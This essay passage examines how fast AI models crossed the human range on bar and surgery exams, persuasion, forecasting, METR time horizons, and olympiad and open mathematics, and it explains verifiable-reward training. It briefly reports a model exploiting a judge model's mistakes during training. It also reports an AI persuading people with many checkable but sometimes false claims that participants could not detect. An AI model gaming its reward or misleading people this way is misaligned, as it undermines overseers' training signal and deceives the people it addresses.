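The entry and exit dates both depend on when somebody ran the test. If researchers first compare models with weak performers when the models are already well ahead, the recorded entry date is too late and the crossing looks shorter than it was. If nobody recruits champions until years after a model could have beaten them, the exit date is too late and the crossing looks longer than it was. Both problems affect language models, because researchers mostly test them against whoever is convenient, usually paid online participants or people sitting a professional exam.

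The choice of human comparison group can matter even more than the dates. A trainee surgeon who does poorly on an exam is at the bottom of the range for trainee surgeons but near the top of the range for people in general, most of whom would do little better than guess.

### Exam results from 2020 to 2023

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was already ahead of many people at a few things. OpenAI's researchers reported that it answered 65% of a set of SAT analogy questions correctly after seeing some examples, while college applicants averaged 57%. But it was arguably not yet in the human range on legal reasoning. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, reports that it scored rather low at interpreting statutes.

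In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, and put that score at about the 90th percentile of candidates. GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. A few months earlier, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had found that GPT-3.5 scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice part, but below the 58 to 62% that a candidate typically needs there.

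The jump was larger still on the exam that American plastic surgeons take during training. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly, placing it at the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainees. GPT-4 answered 78% correctly and reached the 97th percentile. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, had come out less than four months before GPT-4.

This result comes closest, of the language model results described here, to Yudkowsky's illustration of a crossing in a month. It also shows how much the speed of a crossing depends on which people the model is compared with. A gain of 27 percentage points took the model past 94% of the trainees because they had all studied the same material and scored close together. Someone with no medical training would score far below all of them, and nobody recorded when a model first passed such a person.

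GPT-4's bar exam result looked weaker on re-examination. The legal scholar Eric Martínez pointed out in 2023 that the 90th-percentile figure was based on a February sitting in Illinois. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), summarising his work, explains that many February candidates failed in July and score well below candidates in general. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and about the 48th of those who passed. On the essays alone, he put it at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. He did confirm its multiple-choice score of about 76%.

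The same 298 points put GPT-4 near the top of the range or in the middle of it, depending on the comparison group. Percentiles can also hide differences at the top. GPT-4 got the highest possible mark in a school-level biology exam, but OpenAI's chart shows this as the 85th percentile because 15% of candidates get that mark. *Caveat Lector* adds that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam only once, and that nobody had repeated the experiment.

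### Broad measures of progress

Exams like these soon become too easy to distinguish new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem because it can rely on harder benchmarks as models master the easier ones. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 on this index and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 166 or 167, depending on the edition of the estimates.

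A single number obscures some unevenness even among the tasks the index covers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead with 167.

The index includes no human scores. Epoch set the scale by fixing the scores of two AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 therefore means "as capable as GPT-5" and does not place a model above or below a competent adult. People could take the same benchmarks and be scored, but a specialist would do well on a few and badly on the rest, so the comparison would again depend on who was tested.

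METR's time horizon seems closer to a human measure because it is expressed in human working time. METR times people with relevant expertise on software tasks, then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the method, found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026. That is at least a 270-fold increase, or about eight doublings in three years, one every four and a half months. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the task set contains too few long tasks.

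The early doublings may have been easier than the later ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Fithian reports that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 fell in this easier range, so a chart of horizons overstates progress just after GPT-4 relative to later progress.

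We can't tell when a model reaches human level even by measuring tasks in human hours. Most people can't program and would fail nearly all of METR's tasks however long they had, so GPT-4, with a horizon of three and a half minutes, was already better than the average adult at this kind of work. But a good engineer can finish a three-month project, and a model with a 16-hour horizon usually can't. By this measure, models entered the human range at programming no later than 2023 and could still be in it.

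The horizons may also not apply outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compares them with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He argues that the real tasks are messier, that models manage only much shorter ones, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR has acknowledged the gap between tidy tasks and real ones. If Naam is right, models are further from leaving the human range than the chart suggests. However, his data come from tasks that employees chose to give to an AI, and people hand over harder tasks as models improve.

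### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

Researchers have directly compared models with people of several skill levels at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the tests of political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat unrelated to politics.

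The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after coaching. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

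| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament for online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The best individual human reached an estimated 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI. Another experiment compared donations to the charity Save the Children with what participants gave after an unrelated chat. The AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

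These figures fit Yudkowsky's drawing better than anything in chess does. The gap between a random online worker and an elite debater was 3.6 points, while the AI beat the debaters in the same experiment by 4.6. At persuading strangers by text, the human range looks fairly narrow, with at least as much room above it. The full range is somewhat wider, because a random worker isn't the worst human persuader.

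The AI won with longer and faster messages, which complicates the comparison. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Persuasion was also more closely related to the number of checkable claims than to the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The model was arguably level with the best humans at choosing what to say and far above them in how much it could say. Months later, most of the effect had gone, with 1.9 points remaining for the AI and no detectable effect for the humans.

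Language models had left the human range of persuasiveness by the spring of 2026 at the latest, judging by when the researchers re-contacted participants. Nobody has a good date for when they entered it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI was about as persuasive as people on average, so models had been somewhere in the range for a while. However, those studies used different tasks and weaker human opponents.

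### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting suits this kind of test because a model can't have memorised answers that nobody knows yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares bots built by outside developers with a paid team of ten professional forecasters. Its head-to-head score is zero for a tie and negative if the humans won.

The team of top bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the score was −1.25, and *Spring 2026 FutureEval Analysis* (Wilson, 2026) called the gap "nearly gone". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a score of −0.26, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked bots and humans individually.

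The bots' score can't show to within a few months when they caught up, because it evidently depends a good deal on which questions come up and which people answer them. It got worse over the nine months before mid-2025, even though the models behind the bots were improving, so the apparent leap in the following year may partly reflect a change in questions or people. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI might pass its professionals by the middle of 2027. It based this on models with a standard prompt rather than on the tournament bots, which do better with specially built tools.

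An AI won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI level with superforecasters, the small group of people with the best records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI company calls such tournament wins "exhibition results" and thinks they fall short of a strict head-to-head test. A year earlier, the same writer had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters at all.

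The human range in forecasting is wide by at least one measure. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI seems to have reached the top of that range without clearly exceeding it, and it is not known when it passed ordinary forecasters.

### Where models still trail

Models do worse when success depends on judgement. METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe these measurements as harder to make than before. METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one of these, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable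 Tasks* (2026). Models also designed tests of AI, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

In a similar check at Epoch AI, researcher Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from the organisation and compared the results with what it expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met that standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. Research staff are a select group, so this doesn't show that the models are below the average office worker. But it does show that a model can get a record score on the index and still be unable to replace a particular competent human.

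The table puts these results together. "Unknown" means that no suitable comparison fixes the date.

| Ability and human baselines | First past the low baseline | First past the top baseline | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic surgery exam, 3rd to 97th percentile of trainees | GPT-3.5, late 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | under 4 months |
| Bar exam, 10th to 90th percentile of February candidates | GPT-3.5, late 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | under 4 months |
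| Bar exam, weakest to strongest candidates who passed | GPT-4, March 2023 | unknown | unknown |
| Persuasion by text, random workers to elite debaters | unknown | by spring 2026 | unknown |
| Forecasting, ordinary forecasters to Metaculus professionals | unknown | about level in summer 2026 | unknown |
| Scoring philosophical arguments, weak to typical human scorers | unknown | not by November 2026 | unfinished |
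| Research office work, novice to Epoch employee | unknown | not by November 2026 | unfinished |
| General impression, "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein" | 2023 or 2024 | disputed | at least 2 years if unfinished |

The only crossings that were both short and complete are on exams, where the people at the bottom and top of the range had all trained for the same test. The last row is the closest to what Yudkowsky was talking about and the hardest to measure. He said AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level with GPT-4o and o1, which were two to two and a half years old by December 2026. GPT-4 was more than three and a half years old by then. The strongest evidence that this crossing has finished comes from results in mathematics and programming.

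### Whether progress changed pace

If something about the human level slowed models down or sped them past it, the trend in broad measures of capability should change there. There was something like a pause after GPT-4, which led Epoch AI's index for about a year. Epoch AI notes that no later model has led for even a third as long. In early 2024, people who expected models to stall near human level could have taken the pause as evidence that they were right.

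Progress sped up in 2024. The best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April, compared with 8 in the two years before. Time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but only by 6 among models without reasoning training.

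The difference between 14 and 6 points a year gives some support to Thane Ruthenis's view that imitating human text yields less once models are roughly human. But laboratories also moved their best people and much of their computing power to reasoning models, which would have slowed non-reasoning models anyway. Since 6 points a year is only a little below the old rate of about 8, progress from imitation seems to have slowed modestly rather than stopped.

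The pace of progress changed across many tasks at the same time, even though models were at very different distances from the human level on them. In 2024 models were already far ahead of people in general knowledge, within the human range in persuasion, and well behind people in long software projects. A barrier at the human level should have slowed each ability when it reached that level, and so at different times. A change in training methods explains the simultaneous change much better.

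Progress may have sped up again since. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, and METR thinks the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the key evidence from the public version. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

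The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argued early in 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expected this growth to slow, probably in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest. The METR report found no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic by October, though METR had little confidence that it understood the possible bottlenecks.

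Even at double speed, no crossing on record comes close to taking only hours. Language models overtook whole groups of exam candidates in months, but they have spent years in the human range on broader tasks, and on some they are still there. This is much faster than in chess, where programs took about 49 years to cross the range. If the crossing began with GPT-3's analogies in 2020 and ends only when models can do the work of Epoch's staff, it had been under way for more than six years by the end of 2026.

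## Reasoning models in competition mathematics and programming

For anyone who still defends the claim that AI would cross the human range of intelligence almost at once, contests are the best place to start. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, could solve one or two of the fifteen problems on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard exam for school students, and it programmed worse than almost nine in ten competitors on the website Codeforces. By September 2025, AI had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest.

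Most of these gains came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so they also test the idea that training on human text kept earlier models near the human level.

### How a model learns from checked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek started with a pretrained language model and gave it no worked solutions to copy. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, with enough randomness that the answers differed. A program then checked the final number against the known answer for mathematics problems and ran the model's code on a set of tests for programming problems. The model received no reward for the reasoning that led to an answer.

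The training program next compares each answer with the other 15 answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Two safeguards limit how far a single step can change those probabilities and how far the model can drift from a recent copy of itself.

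Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the reward for proper formatting. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
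| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, so an approach that worked once in sixteen attempts soon becomes common. But when all sixteen attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in sixteen attempts 81% of the time. With a 1% chance per attempt, that falls to 15%, and with a chance of one in ten thousand, it falls to 0.16%. This kind of training therefore requires a model that can already solve some of its training problems some of the time.

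DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three days of training. This training raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about two problems out of fifteen to almost twelve. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final score as 71.0%, presumably from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper. Either score is well above the average for human entrants.

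R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training. It began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how, and it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. Accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length after about 8,200 training steps.

### From the 11th percentile to the 99.8th

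DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which had announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, an exam for American school students who did well in an earlier round. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 exam, though its appendix gives 9.3%. It reports that o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts.

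OpenAI said that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a high school mathematics competition. It achieved that ranking by scoring 13.9 out of 15 with 1,000 attempts at each problem. With one attempt per problem, as students get, o1 averaged 11.1.

Its successor, o3, scored 95.2% on the 2024 exam and 98.4% on the 2025 one with a tool for running Python code. Students aren't allowed a calculator, and OpenAI (2025) warned against comparing such scores with those of models that had no tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier.

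The rise in programming was steeper still. Codeforces is a website that holds live programming contests and gives competitors a rating like a chess player's. OpenAI tested its models on simulated contests, using problems published after the models' training data ended, with the usual limits on time and memory. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports these results:

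| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile of human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the paper on o3 in February 2025, so OpenAI's models took at most nine months to get from the 11th percentile to the 99.8th. The people between those points were widely spread in ability, unlike the trainee surgeons. Under the chess formula, a gap of 1,916 rating points gives the stronger side odds of about 60,000 to 1. Chess programs, which gained 43 points a year, would have taken about 45 years to gain that many. Points in the two contests aren't equivalent, but no plausible conversion would account for the difference between nine months and decades.

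This is the best evidence for claim C from any language model. One weakness is that GPT-4o was not the first AI to program at the level of a weak competitor. DeepMind's AlphaCode roughly matched the median Codeforces competitor in February 2022, and AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile by the end of 2023. These systems wrote up to a million candidate programs for each problem and then filtered them, which is a clumsier approach than o3's, but the crossing still began with AlphaCode.

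OpenAI's models also improved quickly because the company was rapidly increasing the computing power it used. OpenAI says that o3 used about ten times as much as o1, both in reinforcement learning and in thinking about each answer, and that o1's scores improved smoothly as either amount increased. On its charts, which plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase brings a broadly similar gain. A laboratory can multiply a small amount of computing power by ten in a few months, but it can't do that many times. The models may therefore have crossed the human range quickly more because progress was unusually fast than because the range is narrow.

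### Medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems over two days. Half of the contestants receive medals, and roughly one in twelve gets gold.

In July 2024 Google's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days, far longer than students are given. One of the systems, AlphaProof, was a specialised program that wrote proofs in a formal language. General-purpose models were still well behind. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted before the 2025 contest that the best general-purpose models could solve two of the six problems in a similar American competition.

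That July, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*), enough for a gold medal. Five students outscored them with perfect scores. In a statement quoted under a post by Redwood Research, OpenAI emphasised that its entrant was a language model and "not a specific formal math system".

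In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, claimed that their models had scored 42 out of 42. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that companies had to answer within a time limit and received the problems only after the students had finished. Xiaohongshu said that no human had intervened and that the organisers had graded its answers. Seven of the 666 students got full marks, so the claimed scores would put both models level with the top 1%. An investor said that four other models also scored 42 when he tested them himself on the same problems.

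AI reached a similar point sooner in programming contests. At the September 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of much harder mathematics problems, and its Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are research-level. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems across all tiers, and replaced Tier 4's original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the corrected set in September 2026. Faulty problems can't explain most of the rise, because a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the original tier even if 42% of its problems had been impossible to answer as written.

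Here are the crossing times in each field.

| Contest and baselines | Low baseline | High baseline | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one or two problems to the top 500 US students | GPT-4o, May 2024 | o1 with 1,000 attempts, September 2024 | 4 months |
| Codeforces, 11th to 99.8th percentile, OpenAI's models only | GPT-4o, May 2024 | early o3, by February 2025 | 9 months |
| Contest programming by any AI, median competitor to best university team | AlphaCode, February 2022 | OpenAI's ICPC system, September 2025 | 43 months |
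| IMO, top quarter to top 1% of contestants | Google, July 2024 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu, July 2026 | 2 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 5% to 97.6% | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |

The last row doesn't show a crossing of the human range, because nobody has ranked mathematicians on Tier 4 and few could attempt problems outside their own specialty. The IMO row starts high in the human range, since a silver medallist is already exceptional among teenagers. AIME entrants have passed a selection round, so even the weakest are some way above the average student. The shortest times come from comparing one company's models or from excluding most people from the human range.

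The results in the table still seem to fit claim C far better than the chess results do. Counting from the median, the crossing took somewhat more than forty months in contest programming and about six hundred months in chess, compared with one month in Yudkowsky's illustration.

### The bet with Christiano

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano also disagreed publicly about the IMO in November 2021, and Christiano set down the terms of a bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, but said that silver or bronze wouldn't surprise him.

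They staked reputation, measured in bits:

credit = log₂(winner's probability for what happened ÷ loser's probability for it)

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16 ÷ 8), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(92 ÷ 84), about an eighth of a bit. After the 2025 results, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

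This is almost certainly the bet that Yudkowsky mentioned winning in his 2025 defence, a few weeks after the medals. He didn't name the bet, but nothing else on record fits. Christiano also wrote in his post that the two had looked for other disagreements that could be settled in time and found none that were clear-cut enough.

Yudkowsky's win may be only weak evidence for his view. He also thought gold was unlikely, though he gave it twice the probability Christiano did, and Christiano said neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of his own intuition about a field he had never worked in. He didn't think it provided much evidence about deep facts about intelligence or about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields.

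But Christiano also wrote in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The odds imply roughly the same increase. If an early gold medal is twice as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that isn't, 30% becomes 46%. So by his own standard the result was real evidence for Yudkowsky's side, though not for a crossing in weeks. AI's results at the IMO improved by one step a year, from silver to gold to full marks.

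### What pretraining had already supplied

If reinforcement learning can take a model past human examples, that would support the explanation that AI crossed the human range slowly because it learned by imitating people. DeepSeek's researchers similarly write that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of its examples, and one of their results resembles what happened in Go. When they fine-tuned their model on a few thousand examples of human-style reasoning, it scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Further reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 74.0%. They attribute the drop to the small number of examples.

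But the same paper also contains evidence that the training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. It concludes that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, which the paper says were not included on purpose. In the paper's account, pretraining let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

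In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models and their reinforcement-trained versions the same problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The reinforcement-trained versions did much better when each model had one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and often overtook them when given many.

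An invented example with ten problems shows how that can happen. The pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt. Training raises this to 90% on seven problems and lowers it to zero on the other three, because the model now sticks to methods that don't work there. On a single attempt at each problem, the pretrained model solves 5% of them on average and the trained model 63%. After a hundred attempts at each, the averages are 99% for the pretrained model and 70% for the trained one.

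Critics replied that many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. The AIME has only a thousand possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore required the reasoning to be correct as well as the answer, and found that the trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and reported that it could solve some puzzles on which the original model failed every time.

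OpenAI's programming results fit a middle position. In September 2024 a version of o1 entered the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO, under contest rules. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem and scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. When OpenAI let it submit 10,000 per problem, it scored 362, just above the threshold for gold. A later version of o3 attempted the same problems and scored 396 with only 50 submissions per problem. The o1 version could apparently already do most of what o3 did reliably, but only once in a great many attempts.

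The distinction matters less for claim C than for predicting further progress. A model that solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts is useless to anyone who can't recognise the right attempt, so making success reliable is a large practical gain, even if it adds no new ability in Yue's sense. If training only makes existing abilities reliable, its gains should run out once it has done so, and further progress will have to wait for better pretraining. If training can keep adding abilities, as the Nvidia result suggests on a small scale, progress need not be limited to what people have written. Researchers have run these tests on fairly small open models, so the results are weak evidence about systems like GPT-6 Astra.

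### Tasks without an answer key

DeepSeek's paper has an unusually clear comparison between tasks that a program can check and tasks that it can't. DeepSeek trained the final R1 model in stages and tested it after each one. During a stage devoted to reasoning problems, its AIME score rose from 59.0 to 74.0, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers general requests, rose only from 50.1 to 55.8. During a later stage, which added rewards based on human preferences, the AIME score rose by less than 2 points and the AlpacaEval score by 25.

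Training on checkable problems carried over only weakly to open-ended ones. To reward open-ended answers directly, DeepSeek had to use another model as a judge. The researchers used this reward for just the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because longer training led the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. They expect machines to surpass people at anything a program can reliably check, but regard tasks like writing as an unsolved problem.

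In OpenAI's early results, human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not on some natural-language tasks. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-4o in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. Physics questions can more often be answered by calculation, which may explain the order of these gains.

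Reasoning training also brought some gains outside competitions. It helped o1 and o3 fix bugs in real software projects, which are less tidy than contest problems, though tests still decide whether a fix works. OpenAI also says that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks, with particular strength in programming, consulting and coming up with ideas. But this is the company's own summary, and o3 may have improved for reasons other than reasoning training. Models' continued failures at scoring philosophical arguments and at Epoch AI's office work suggest that any spread of these gains beyond competitions was far from complete by late 2026.

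If AI crosses the human range quickly on checkable tasks, the effects could still be wide if enough important work is checkable or can be made so. Developers choose what to build tests for, and they have strong commercial reasons to build more tests.

### From contests to open problems

Problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an hour or two, whereas a research mathematician often doesn't know whether the statement they are trying to prove is true. A model that gets full marks at the IMO is therefore near the top of one age group at one kind of mathematics, but it may still be far below the best research mathematicians.

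Open problems avoid this limit because nobody has solved them. Epoch AI collected 68 of the many that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two, or 3%. Because the set is small, the true success rate on similar problems could be from under 1% to about 10%.

That result is low compared with 97.6% on FrontierMath, but most mathematicians given the same 68 problems and a similar budget would presumably solve none. The test has no human baseline, so it can't be used to place AI within the human range. It does show that a nearly perfect score on problems with known answers is weak evidence of how well AI will do on problems without them.

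On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of claimed results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and has revised 14 others.

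Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Human readers have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Only 17 of the 722 manuscripts have been corrected or withdrawn, which may mean that the work is good or that few people have managed to read it yet. One mathematician called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

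Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody can calculate a success rate. The rate for 372 successes would be 11% if there were 3,000 failures and 4% if there were 9,000. The 4% rate would be close to Epoch AI's result on the Erdős problems. The successes alone show what the model can sometimes do, as the best of 10,000 submissions did for o1.

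On 8 September OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and the company took another 17 to formalise and check it.

The status of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof is unsettled. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through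 a controversial loophole. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, have accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the proof could still be valid, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

In late October the company announced three more results and released its model's work on two of them: an extension of the Kakeya conjecture to any number of dimensions, and a disproof of a widely believed hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third result concerns another Millennium Prize Problem. Its 1,147-page proof remains unpublished while five physicists decide what to do with it, and it should count for very little until others can read it.

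AI has gone beyond contest mathematics, since a Lean proof of a correctly stated open problem is a new result even if it is unreadable. Whether AI has reached the top of the human range depends partly on what mathematicians value. They choose questions, build theories and explain why something is true, and this work can't be checked against an answer key. Some people suspect that OpenAI's model chose several of the questions itself, because those questions were so specialised or contradicted what experts believed, but OpenAI did not answer when asked.

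On the generous assumption that the Navier–Stokes proof marks the top of the human range, the crossing took at least three years and ten months, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to September 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored at about the 70th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, so it was already ahead of many school leavers.

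## Whether the relevant general capability has been reached

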